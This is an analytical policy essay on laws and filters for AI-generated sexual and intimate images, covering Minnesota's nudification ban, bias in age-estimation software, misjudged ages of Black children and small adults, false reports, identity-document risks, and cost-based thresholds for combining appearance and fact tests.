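Minnesota's ban on nudification technology took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the test is whether a generated image contains a realistic "intimate part" that the original did not. By that description, the rule depends on comparing the two images, and the consent of the person shown is irrelevant.

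xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it was overbroad and restricted speech because of its content. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after its enactment and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. On 2 October, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

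The Minnesota rule applies regardless of consent, which makes it easier for companies to apply but also easier to attack as overbroad. It prevents an adult from requesting a nude image of herself, which is lawful speech. A version limited to identifiable people who had not consented would be safer under the First Amendment, but companies would need a way to find out who had consented.

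## Who bears the cost of mistakes and of proof

Appearance rules are hardest on people whose looks mislead viewers or software. Fact rules burden whoever has to prove an age, an identity or a lack of consent, and do little for people who have no proof.

### Age estimates by sex and region of birth

NIST uses the country of birth of the people in its immigration-office photographs as a rough substitute for ethnicity. It groups the countries into six broad regions: two in Africa, three in Asia, and Eastern Europe. East Africa, for example, consists of Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, according to NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026). The comparison leaves out people born in the Americas or Western Europe.

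In *FATE*, a presentation of NIST's results up to April 2025, Hanaoka (2025) reported that the average error ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Errors were larger for women than for men.

The newest age-estimation software is more accurate for some of the groups on which earlier software made the largest errors. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest average error of any submission for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men, and for South Asian women, at 2.5 years. In May, Biometric Update reported that demographic gaps were shrinking among the newest algorithms. Innovatrics had cut its average error for East Africans of both sexes to below 3.5 years, and Cognitec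 had reduced its error for East African women.

So the gaps in average error are narrowing but have not closed. ROC's algorithm ranked only 12th and 13th for East Asians. On a different set of pictures, US mugshots, Yoti's latest algorithm had an average error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30, according to the company's chief executive, cited in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. A company that bought its software two years ago gets none of these improvements until it upgrades.

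Average error does not show whether the software overestimates or underestimates a group's age. NIST's yes-or-no test at age 18 gives some indication of this. In May 2026 a new algorithm from Entrust wrongly placed 6.0% of adult women and 12.8% of adult men below the limit. Shufti, another developer, reported that its algorithm passed 20.2% of underage girls as adults. In the August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys at a challenge age of 25. Most software therefore seems to mistake girls for adults more often than it does boys, which is a bad error for a filter meant to stop sexual images of minors.

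The same edition breaks the error down by region. The table gives the share of 17-year-olds whom each company's latest algorithm at the time estimated to be 25 or older.

| Developer | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Cognitec | 8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
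| Innovatrics | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

The margins of error are up to about five percentage points, but many of the differences are larger. Cognitec's average over all groups was 2.7%, but its rate was 8% for East African girls and zero for East European boys. Dermalog's algorithm did worst on girls from Eastern Europe, so no single group always fares worst.

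Neurotechnology's algorithms show how unevenly these problems get fixed. The first passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and the second passed 10%, but the rate for East Asian boys barely changed, from 36% to 37%.

Better training data would probably help. A 2026 government study cited by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, described the shortage of high-quality, representative data as the main barrier to accuracy and fairness. According to the study, the market is unlikely to solve this by itself.

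### What a two-year bias does

A small consistent bias can change error rates a great deal. The hypothetical estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, and the cut-off here is 18. If the software underestimates one group's ages by two years, 20-year-olds in that group get an average estimate of 18, so half of them fall below the cut-off, compared with 25% without the bias. If it overestimates another group's ages by two years, 63% of that group's 17-year-olds pass, compared with 37% without the bias.

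| How the software reads the group | 17-year-olds wrongly allowed | 20-year-olds wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately on average | 37% | 25% |
| Two years too young | 16% | 50% |
| Two years too old | 63% | 9% |

Underestimating the ages of people in a group burdens its young-looking adults but protects its children better. Overestimating their ages does the reverse, leaving some children less protected.

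A service cannot correct both biases with one cut-off. If it raises the cut-off from 18 to 20, the pass rate for 17-year-olds in the group whose ages the software overestimates returns to 37%, but the software then blocks half of the 20-year-olds whose ages it estimates without bias. A separate cut-off for each group would correct both biases, but the service would then have to sort people by race and sex before estimating their age, and it would make mistakes in the sorting too.

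The percentages also don't show how errors are distributed among individuals. If software blocks 25% of 20-year-olds, it might block each of them a quarter of the time or the same quarter of them every time. Real errors appear to follow the second pattern in part. NIST's algorithms, for example, overestimated Noah Kalina's age in nearly every photograph. A 20-year-old woman who looks 17 will probably be refused repeatedly, while most people her age never notice the filter.

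### Misjudging the age of Black children

People make biased age judgments too, and the best-known evidence concerns Black boys in the United States. In *The Essence of Innocence* (2014), Goff and colleagues showed photographs of boys aged 10 to 17, alongside descriptions of crimes, to undergraduates, most of them white women. When the crime was serious, the students overestimated the ages of Black boys by about four and a half years on average, enough to make a boy of 13 and a half seem 18. Their errors for white and Latino boys were smaller. Police officers who did a similar task overestimated Black boys' ages by about as much as the students did.

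These studies were small, and the descriptions of crimes may have caused part of the error, so a content moderator looking at a picture without such a description may not be wrong by four and a half years.

Research on Black girls is closer to the subject of sexual images but measures perceived age less directly. Epstein, Blake and González surveyed 325 American adults for *Girlhood Interrupted* (2017), asking some about Black girls and others about white girls. Respondents thought Black girls needed less protection and knew more about sex than white girls of the same age. But they answered questions about girls in general and did not estimate anyone's age from a photograph.

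*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reviews evidence that people see Black girls as older and more sexually experienced than white girls, a pattern researchers call adultification, and finds the same bias in AI models. The image generators it tested tended to depict Black girls as older than white girls. An age classifier may then pass an image of a Black girl because the generator made her look older than the prompt specified.

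An appearance rule can build this bias into the law. If most viewers would take a Black 15-year-old for an adult, a reasonable-viewer test may treat her as an adult without any legal error by the viewers. Under a fact rule, proof of age corrects the mistake when a photograph shows a real girl, but when the girl is invented, the viewers' impression decides. Courts could tell jurors about the bias, and companies could test their filters with viewers of different backgrounds, but the test would still depend on impressions.

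### Adults whose bodies mislead viewers

The opposite error affects adults who look younger than they are, such as the San Juan actress. Many adult women are small without looking like minors, but a viewer who relies on height, weight or breast size will misjudge some of them.

Australia's classification rules bar approval of publications with offensive depictions of people who are, or appear to be, under 18. In 2010 the Australian Sex Party claimed that officials were rejecting pictures of adult women because their breasts were small. The Classification Board denied that breast size determined its decisions. The party was campaigning against censorship, and its claim does not show how many women the rule affected.

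There is even less evidence about adults of short stature and disabled adults. Clinicians have long described a tendency to treat short people as younger than they are. In a word-association test, Robey, Beckley and Kirschner (2006) found that participants linked disability with childlike traits. Neither line of research measured how often viewers misjudge age in pictures. NIST's data can't show this for either group, because its photographs are labelled with age and, for some sets, sex and country of birth, but not height or disability.

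Facial age-estimation software may judge the ages of some of these adults more accurately than people do. It analyzes only the face, so it cannot mistake a 30-year-old woman for a child on the basis of her being four feet tall. It may still misjudge a face shaped by a genetic condition if its training data included few people with that condition. If a company replaces the software with a model that assesses the whole body, height can cause errors again, and the model may still misjudge people with genetic conditions that affect the face.

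### Filters that sexualise women's bodies

An image filter usually has to assess both whether the person looks underage and whether the picture is sexual. Bias in the second assessment can cause unequal refusals even if the age estimates are unbiased.

In a 2023 investigation for The Guardian, the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran ordinary photographs through commercial image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The tools often rated everyday pictures of women as more suggestive than comparable pictures of men. Microsoft's classifier scored two women in underwear at 96% for "raciness" and two men in underwear at 14%. All three companies' tools also flagged a photograph of a clinical breast examination published by the US National Cancer Institute.

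The journalists also tested Microsoft's tool on Mauro himself. He scored 22% with a bare chest and long trousers, and 97% after he put on a bra, even though the bra covered more of his body. The classifier had apparently learned to treat women's clothing as a sign of sexual content.

This was a journalistic test of selected pictures, so it cannot give an error rate for all images of women. The problem also affects real users. In 2020 an automated system on Instagram removed a post from Brazil about the symptoms of breast cancer, even though Meta's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. Meta restored the post, and the Oversight Board criticised the company for relying on automation without enough human checking.

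Errors in judging sexual content and age can compound. Suppose a filter wrongly marks 10% of beach photographs of women as sexual and 2% of those of men, and its age estimator misreads a quarter of 20-year-olds as minors, regardless of sex. If the errors are independent, the filter will treat 2.5% of beach photographs of 20-year-old women as sexual images of minors, compared with 0.5% of those of 20-year-old men.

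Companies rarely publish the numbers that would test this, such as separate refusal rates for acceptable pictures of women and of men.

### Refusals, closed accounts and police reports

A user whose image request is wrongly refused usually loses a few minutes and a picture. If the same mistake leads a company to close the user's account or report them to the authorities, the user can lose far more, so an error rate tolerable for refusals may be much too high for reports.

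In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google, where software flagged them as possible child abuse. Google closed his account, which held his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in 2022, calling him Mark.

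The San Francisco police then obtained a warrant for everything in the account. An investigator concluded that Mark had committed no crime but could not reach him because his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company still refused to restore the account.

Google misjudged the purpose of Mark's pictures. His son was a child, so a perfect age estimator would not have helped. But a sexual photograph of a 20-year-old who looks 17 could start the same process, and her partner might have to explain it to the police.

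US law gives providers a strong reason to report when in doubt. They must report apparent child pornography once they know of it, and the largest face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure. Providers also have broad protection from lawsuits over their reports, so the person named in a mistaken report bears most of the harm.

Irish police figures give some idea of how often reports are wrong. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the police received 4,192 referrals from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2020. They confirmed 852 as child sexual abuse material and classed 471, about 11%, as false positives. The rest fell into neither group, often because the police could not act on them. The figures do not show how many of the 471 involved adults who looked young. The council also found that the police had kept data on people they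 had cleared.

People who favour strict filters can fairly answer that most mistaken blocks only stop a picture from being generated, which is a tiny loss compared with the harm of an abusive image. A woman who is refused a swimsuit picture can take a photograph or use another tool, but a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her cannot undo it. Many people would accept a service refusing a thousand harmless requests if that were necessary to prevent one such image.

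That is a good argument for accepting some refusals, but it leaves out who suffers the losses. A thousand refusals are a nuisance when spread across a thousand users, but when they are concentrated on a few small or disabled women, those women repeatedly see software classify their bodies as indecent or childlike. An adult performer who uses these tools for work can also lose income. A company can accept a high overall refusal rate and still owe the people it refuses most often an explanation, a working appeal process and some effort to reduce the error.

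The argument that a wrongly refused image is only a small loss does not apply to closed accounts and police reports. A company can refuse an image because a figure might look 17 and still require a person to examine the evidence before closing an account.

### Identity documents and consent records

The obvious way to correct a mistaken impression is to show a document, so people whom the software misjudges have to give up some privacy that others keep. For example, a man who looks 50 passes an age check with his face, but a woman of 23 who looks 17 has to hand over her passport.

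Documents that users submit to prove their age can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained images of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The attackers had broken into the systems of a supplier that handled customer support, including appeals over users' ages. Some of these users had therefore sent their documents only to dispute a decision about their age.

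The danger is greater for adult performers, because many work under a stage name to keep relatives, landlords and stalkers from finding them. In 2011 a website published the real names of more than 12,000 current and former performers. In 2020 researchers at the review site vpnMentor found an unsecured archive belonging to PussyCash, a network of live-camera sites. It contained passport scans and signed release forms from more than 4,000 models, which are records that age and consent rules encourage companies to keep.

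Section 2257 requires producers to record a performer's date of birth and every name the performer has ever used, including maiden names, nicknames and aliases. A transgender performer may therefore have to disclose a name she abandoned years ago, and the record links it permanently to her work.

Transgender people often have documents that do not match their appearance. Only 11% of the nearly 28,000 respondents to the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey said all their identity documents carried their preferred name and gender. Of those who had shown a document that did not match their gender presentation, 32% reported harassment, refusal of service or assault. The survey recruited volunteers, so its percentages may not hold for all transgender Americans. Still, a check that compares a selfie with an old passport photo could easily reject an honest user or expose her to a hostile reviewer.

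Software that compares the two pictures also makes more errors for some groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that the rate at which face matchers confuse two different people varies with age, sex and region of birth. The rate varies even with excellent photographs, mainly because some faces are more alike in the software's measurements. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences remained. A stranger is more likely to pass as a person from a group with a high false-match rate and give consent in her name.

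Documents are still far better evidence of age than a face, as the San Juan trial showed. But a legislature or company that demands documents should count the risk of exposure among the rule's harms, and performers will bear much of that risk.

### When nobody has papers

The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. A rule based on true age gives these people little protection in practice unless someone can establish their age another way, often by looking at them.

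British asylum law has produced unusually good records of what happens when people's treatment depends on a fact they may be unable to prove. Applicants must be under 18 to receive a child's protection, but many arrive without documents. Jha (2026) explains in *Classified Before Heard* that officials must treat someone who claims to be a child as one unless two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age significantly over 18. The applicant cannot appeal against this initial decision and can challenge it only through judicial review.

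Officers still make many mistakes under a test that sounds generous to applicants. Jha cites a report by three charities that counted more than 1,300 children wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. Another group of charities recorded at least 326 in the second half of 2025. In a sample of 100 decisions examined by the official inspector of borders, local authorities later reconsidered 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and found that 22 were children.

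The 29 had their cases reconsidered, and people with strong claims to be children were probably more likely to get that far, so the figure does not mean that officers are wrong about three-quarters of the people they call adults. It does show that the safeguard fails often, and each failure is serious. A child classed as an adult can end up in adult accommodation or detention, and loses the right to have a responsible adult present at the asylum interview.

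The UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021, reasoning that people should challenge wrong decisions individually. A child wrongly judged to be an adult therefore has to find a lawyer and prove their age without any document that records it.

The Home Office now plans to add facial age estimation at the border in 2027, using software from Cognitec, according to the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which obtained an internal Home Office evaluation of the technology. Jha reports that the system in that evaluation classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults from the low-quality pictures typical of a border. In *Asylum by Algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports questions whether such software is fit for this purpose at all.

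More than 60 civil society groups asked the Home Office to stop, citing discrimination and inaccuracy, according to Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026). In The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026), Maddie Harris of the Humans for Rights Network said the charity had already worked with many children whom the existing process had treated as adults.

The Home Office replied, in a statement quoted by *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, that the software would not replace human judgment and that officers would treat anyone whose age was uncertain as a child until a further assessment. This is the right default if officers follow it. But an estimate of 22 could make an officer feel certain that a 16-year-old is an adult, and the default would then not be applied.

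The same difficulty arises under an image rule when a picture shows a real teenager who has no identity papers. Unless investigators can find a relative, a school record or an earlier dated photograph, a court has to judge her age by how old she looks.

### Victims who must come forward

Fact-based rules about consent usually require the person depicted to say that they did not consent. Removal requests under the Take It Down Act, for example, must include a signature and contact details. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may reasonably hesitate to give a platform her name and confirm that the picture is of her.

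Some services reduce this exposure. StopNCII, run by a British charity, lets an adult turn a picture into a digital fingerprint on her own device. Participating platforms can then look for copies without receiving the picture or learning her name. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of people taken when they were under 18. Both services require the victim to know that the picture exists and to have a copy. They do not cover sites that choose not to take part, and they cannot match a new forgery of the same woman because its fingerprint is different.

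Letting complainants stay anonymous also makes false removal requests easier, so a performer whose income depends on her pictures might prefer that complainants identify themselves.

Some victims will never complain because they have died, have no internet access, or are children who do not understand what has happened. Others cannot recognise themselves because someone has cropped or altered the picture. A law that covers only identifiable victims, such as Colorado's rule for AI-generated material, gives little help to a real child whom nobody can recognise. Children whose families and schools have no contact with the police handling the case are among the least likely to be recognised.

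Congress described this problem when it passed the PROTECT Act in 2003. A 1999 federal court ruling in the western United States had struck down the ban on images that appear to show minors, and the Supreme Court later upheld that ruling. Congress found that prosecutors there had since generally brought only the clearest cases, in which they could identify the child or trace the image's origin. It called these a fraction of the cases worth prosecuting.

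Congress was defending a new law when it made that finding, and it gave no count of the cases prosecutors had dropped. A fact rule also does not strictly require prosecutors to name the child, but realistic generators can make it harder to prove that an unnamed child is real. That proof is easy when police have identified the child, so the children whom police have never found are the most likely to lose protection.

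## Rules that combine appearance with facts

An appearance rule can ban a picture of an adult, and a fact rule can fail to cover a real child whom nobody has identified. Legislatures and companies often combine the two tests to avoid both results, but the effect depends on how they combine them.

### Four designs

Under an "either" rule, the ban applies if the picture meets any one of the tests. Canada's ban on images of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18 works this way. So does a 2024 South Dakota law. *No Face, No Case*, a 2025 law journal note by Jackson, recommends that law to Congress as a model. The law covers an altered picture of a real minor, a picture of a real adult altered to show a minor, and an AI-generated figure indistinguishable from an actual minor. A prosecutor has to prove only one of these.

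A "both" rule applies only when a picture meets the appearance test and the factual test. To convict someone under the Take It Down Act of publishing a forged image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the image looks authentic and that the person shown is identifiable and did not consent. Reasonable doubt on any of these points is enough for an acquittal.

A legislature can also let appearance create a presumption that facts can rebut. Under Ireland's *Child Trafficking and Pornography Act, 1998*, a court treats someone who appears to be a child as a child "unless the contrary is proved", so once the prosecutor shows the appearance, the defendant has to prove the person's real age. The defence in section 2252A of the US Code has a similar effect.

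Under a one-way rule, facts can add protection for the people shown but never remove it. Section 107 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act is close to such a rule. A believable pretence of being under 16 can bring an adult-looking performer within the offence, but only the participants can benefit from a performer's real age.

| Design | What the prosecutor or service must show | Woman of 22 who looks 16 | Girl of 17 who looks 25 | Invented figure who looks 16 |
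|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Appearance or real age | Banned | Banned, if someone proves her age | Banned |
| Both | Appearance and real age | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Presumption | Appearance; real age only if she looks adult | Allowed, if the defendant proves her age | Banned, if the prosecutor proves her age | Depends on whether "she does not exist" is a rebuttal |
| One-way | Appearance, or a fact that extends the ban | Banned | Banned, if someone proves her age | Banned |

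A "both" rule about age would permit sexual photographs of a real 17-year-old who looks older, so it is unsuitable for protecting real children.

The "either" and one-way designs ban the same pictures when the facts are known, but they differ in the evidence they can safely use. Under an "either" rule, evidence about the facts has to be strong enough to justify a ban by itself and, in court, a conviction. A service with a one-way rule can also use weak evidence, such as a typed age, because it can only make the service more cautious.

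Some statutes combine appearance-based and fact-based tests. The Irish definition covers anyone who "is or is depicted as being" a child. A birth certificate proving that a performer was an adult would rebut only the first part, because a court could still find that the film depicted her as a child. For computer-made figures, the Irish Act uses a predominant-impression test like the English one, so a defendant could dispute only whether the predominant impression is of a child.

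### What combining does to error rates

Suppose an appearance test misses 10% of prohibited pictures and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted ones, while a stated-age test misses 30% and wrongly blocks 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one test doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

An "either" rule blocks a picture if at least one test flags it, so it misses 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of prohibited pictures. A "both" rule blocks a picture only if both tests flag it, so it misses 1 − (0.90 × 0.70) = 37% of them. The "either" rule also blocks 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9% of permitted pictures, while the "both" rule blocks 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

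The last two columns apply these rates to a million pictures, of which 1,000 are prohibited.

| Rule | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked | Number wrongly allowed | Number wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance alone | 10% | 5% | 100 | 49,950 |
| Stated age alone | 30% | 2% | 300 | 19,980 |
| Either | 3% | 6.9% | 30 | about 68,900 |
| Both | 37% | 0.1% | 370 | about 1,000 |

Moving from "both" to "either" stops another 340 prohibited pictures and blocks about 68,000 more permitted ones, or 200 for each prohibited picture stopped.

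Under a presumption, the result depends on who can produce proof that the subject is an adult. If four out of five people whom the appearance test wrongly blocks can do so, the share of permitted pictures blocked falls from 5% to 1%. If forged documents also clear 2% of the prohibited pictures the test caught, the share of prohibited pictures allowed rises from 10% to 11.8%.

The two tests are probably not independent, because an image generator draws the figure from the same prompt that contains the stated age. A user who wants to conceal an age from one test also has a reason to conceal it from the other. Among permitted pictures, performers who look young are more likely than others to have captions that stress their youth, so both tests may wrongly flag them.

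If the two tests' errors overlapped as much as these rates allow, the "either" rule would miss 10% of prohibited pictures, the same share as the appearance test alone. The "both" rule would wrongly block 2% of permitted pictures, 20 times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the prompt check and image check together caught 96.1% of the violating images. Two independent checks with the same individual rates would have caught 97.1%. About 27 images escaped both checks, compared with about 20 expected if the checks were independent. This is only slight evidence that the checks' errors overlap, because the difference of seven could be due to chance and the test covered every kind of violation.

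### A cut-off based on costs

When a picture shows a real person, a service can ask how likely it is that the prohibited fact is true, for example that she is under 18. Call that probability p. Let A be the cost of wrongly allowing a picture and B the cost of wrongly blocking one. Allowing the picture has an expected cost of p × A, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

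p > B / (A + B).

If wrongly allowing a sexual picture is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking one, the service should refuse when the chance that the person in it is a minor is above 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. It should therefore refuse even if the person is 98% likely to be an adult, since that leaves a 2% chance that the person is a minor.

The ratio of 99 to 1 is only an illustration, but some of the harm on the A side is well documented. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, 11% of reports of financial sexual extortion with identifiable tactics involved threats that used fabricated sexual images of the child. Under Britain's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, a service that reviews detected intimate images should consider both the potential severity of the harm to the people depicted and the impact of a wrong decision on the user.

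B, the harm done by acting mistakenly, is larger for a police report than for a refused picture. If a mistaken report were as harmful as wrongly allowing the picture, the cut-off for reporting would be 50%.

A service can use the same calculation to decide whether to block a picture when either test flags it or only when both do. If one picture in 1,000 is prohibited, the chance that a flagged picture is prohibited is 0.5% when only the appearance test flags it, 0.4% when only the stated-age test does, and 39% when both do. With a cut-off of 1%, the service should therefore block only when both tests flag the picture. If one picture in 100 is prohibited, the chances for a single flag rise to 5% and 4%, and the service should block when either test flags the picture. If allowing a prohibited picture is treated as 999 times as bad as blocking a permitted one, the cut-off falls to 0.1%, and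 the service should block on either flag at both rates.

Any service that permits some pictures and blocks others is weighing a child's abuse against an adult's inconvenience, though some people will object to comparing them at all. For example, a service that blocks a picture when the probability that it is prohibited reaches 5% is acting as if wrongly allowing a picture were 19 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. If the service states this ratio, other people can at least dispute it.

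### When the person does not exist

The cost rule fails for invented people because they have no real age for p to describe. If the service sets p to zero because no real child is in the picture, the rule will never block a picture of an invented person. If the service uses the estimate from its age software, that estimate does not correspond to any real age.

The service instead has to estimate what viewers would conclude. Suppose it shows a figure to 300 people and 30% of them say that she looks under 18. If the legal test is what most viewers would conclude, the picture is almost certainly permitted, because a sample of that size is very unlikely to be wrong about the majority. The probability to use in the cost rule is the chance that a court applying the legal test would decide that the figure looks under 18. If the service used the share of viewers instead, with a cut-off of 1%, it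 would block a picture even if only one viewer in 50 thought the figure looked under 18.

Because allowing the picture does not injure the person shown, a service also cannot simply reuse the ratio of harms it applies to pictures of real people.

The service often doesn't know whether the person is real, and in those cases part of the original rule still applies. If there is a 20% chance that a picture shows a real person, and a 10% chance that the person, if real, is under 18, there is a 2% chance that it shows a real minor. That is above the 1% cut-off, whatever viewers would say.

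### Typed claims and checked documents

A user can easily type "aged 25" whatever the picture shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the real person in a picture is under 18, and that users attach an adult age to 90% of pictures of adults and 80% of pictures of minors. A stated adult age then lowers the chance that the person is under 18 only from 10% to 9%.

A document that someone else has checked is much stronger evidence of age. If 90% of adults can supply one and 1% of minors get a false one accepted, a valid-looking document lowers the chance that the person is a minor from 10% to about 0.1%, well below the cut-off.

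A typed age can still be strong evidence against the user. If users type an age under 18 for one in ten pictures of minors but only one in 1,000 pictures of adults, that label raises the chance that a picture shows a minor from 10% to 92%. This asymmetry is the best argument for counting a stated age only against the user.

Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* takes a similar approach to claims by third parties. A service should consider supporting information from complainants, including organisations it treats as trusted flaggers, but does not have to accept their opinion that something is illegal. Only a UK court's judgment is binding on the service.

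### Presumptions in criminal trials

In *Virtual Child Pornography*, Slocum (2004), a former Justice Department lawyer in this field, argued that the defence in section 2252A unconstitutionally shifts the burden of proof and suggested replacing it with a presumption. Slocum considered two versions. In the first, the judge tells jurors that they may find that an image shows a real child if it looks like one, which leaves the whole burden on the prosecution. In the second, the judge tells jurors that they must find this unless the defendant offers evidence against it.

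The Supreme Court had already held that a mandatory presumption may not force a defendant to persuade the jury on an element of the crime. It had not decided whether such a presumption could make the defendant produce some evidence, and lower courts disagreed. Slocum also warned that the Court might be stricter in cases involving speech. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), several justices had criticised a law that let jurors infer an intent to intimidate from the burning of a cross.

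The proposal depended on the technology of its time. Congress found no evidence in 2003 that anyone was producing wholly computer-generated child pornography, so an image that looked real almost certainly showed a real child. Slocum acknowledged that the presumption would lose its basis if synthetic images became common. They are now common, so a realistic appearance is much weaker evidence that a child is real.

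Courts have reached a fairly similar result without a formal presumption. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, found that federal prosecutors must prove that the child is real but can rely on the images alone. They do not have to disprove speculation that the images are computer-generated, so a defendant who makes that claim needs some evidence about the particular images. Pfefferkorn notes that this defence has routinely failed and expects the approach to keep working as generators improve. However, those cases mostly date from a period when jurors had seen few convincing fakes. Jurors who see them every week may doubt the images without any prompting from a defence lawyer, and Pfefferkorn accepts that prosecutors may need expert witnesses to persuade them.

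The fairness of a duty to produce evidence also depends on who can get the evidence. The government can compare an image with those of known victims, as Slocum pointed out, and a person who generated the image may have the prompts and the model on their own computer. The duty is therefore fairer to people who generated an image than to people who downloaded one.

### Rules, standards and proposals for reform

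In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court settles afterwards. In that sense, an age limit of 18 is a rule, but "what a reasonable viewer would conclude" is a standard, because nobody has a final answer for a particular picture until a court gives one.

The developer of an image generator can't wait for a court to rule on each picture, so it has to turn the standard into a numerical cut-off. That cut-off will block some pictures that a jury would permit and allow some that a jury would prohibit. Setting a rule in advance is worth the effort when the same question comes up millions of times, whereas a court that sees a few difficult pictures a year can judge each one individually.

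CHILD USA's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM* recommends that every US state at least prohibit images "indistinguishable" from a real child. It offers two state laws as models. New Hampshire's uses a test based on what a reasonable person would conclude, and Florida's covers a fictitious person who resembles a real minor. The paper also proposes extending the law to some material that is now legal, including pictures of children in swimwear shared on forums that fetishise minors.

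That extension responds to a real harm, but it would make a beach photograph that is lawful in a family album unlawful on a forum, even though neither the child's appearance nor any fact about the child has changed. A developer cannot know where a user will post a picture, so this proposal suits forum operators better than makers of image generators.

Jackson wants Congress to replace "identifiable" with "indistinguishable" throughout the federal definition, partly because a defendant might otherwise be acquitted by showing that software made the image. The change could harm some of the children it is meant to help. At present, a crudely altered picture of a recognisable girl can qualify, but under the new wording prosecutors would have to show that the picture looked real. The change would also not solve the First Amendment problem with realistic pictures of invented children. South Dakota's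 law, Jackson's other suggestion, is better for crudely altered pictures because it lists altered pictures of real minors separately.

Jackson also wants juries to judge obscenity by national standards, so that people know the limits in advance. Pfefferkorn worries that relying more on obscenity law would let local prejudice decide who goes to prison, especially when an image shows same-sex conduct. A national standard might reduce that risk, but jurors would still have to guess what the country thinks, and their guesses could reflect the same prejudice.

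### Sexual images of apparent minors

The one-way design is the most practical for a general-purpose image generator. The company refuses to make sexual pictures of anyone who looks under 18, or of an adult-looking figure if the user says she is 15. It ignores claims that a young-looking figure is an adult, because it cannot check them.

A ban based on appearance alone disadvantages adults who look young. A rebuttable presumption would treat them better where someone has reliable records. A studio that generates pictures of its own performers can keep verified proof of their ages and their consent to each alteration, but a company serving millions of strangers usually can't.

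A legislature does not have to use the company's design for its criminal law. A user who is refused a picture loses little, but a conviction can mean years in prison, so a defendant should be able to rely on facts that a filter does not use. In the United States, the Constitution probably requires this for images that are not obscene.

### Intimate images of real adults

The criminal offence depends on both how an image looks and whether the person shown consented. A service rarely has evidence about consent, so it would miss most violations if it applied this rule literally. It can instead presume that a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person is non-consensual unless a record shows otherwise. The Oversight Board recommended roughly this approach to Meta for AI-generated impersonations.

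The presumption should be hardest to rebut once a service knows that an image is non-consensual. The law professor Clare McGlynn objected to Ofcom's draft guidance because it suggested that services examine each new post of such an image for signs of an offence. She wanted services to have a duty to remove the image. An occasional repost may be lawful, for example if the woman shown decides to publish the picture herself, but she can tell the service so, and the service can check her identity. A stranger's claim that she agreed is weak evidence, much like an age that a user types in.

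Ofcom has since decided that services should use digital fingerprints to find known images, including deepfakes. MLex (2026) reported in May that the change was due to take effect in the autumn if Parliament approved it. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, survivors said they still had to search the internet for evidence of their own abuse. Fingerprints can spare them some of that work once an image has first been found.

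### Political satire

Consent is the wrong test for satire, since few politicians would agree to be satirised. Suppose a user generates a realistic picture of a minister asleep in parliament beside an empty bottle. An "either" rule prohibits pictures that show a real person or deceive viewers, so the minister could have this one removed merely because the face is recognisable. A "both" rule would prohibit it only if it also led a reasonable viewer to believe that the scene happened, so a clear label or an absurd setting would protect it.

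B is also larger here, because a service that wrongly blocks satire takes it from voters as well as from the person who made it, and an appeal that succeeds after the election is of little use. If the two kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the service should block only when deception was more likely than not.

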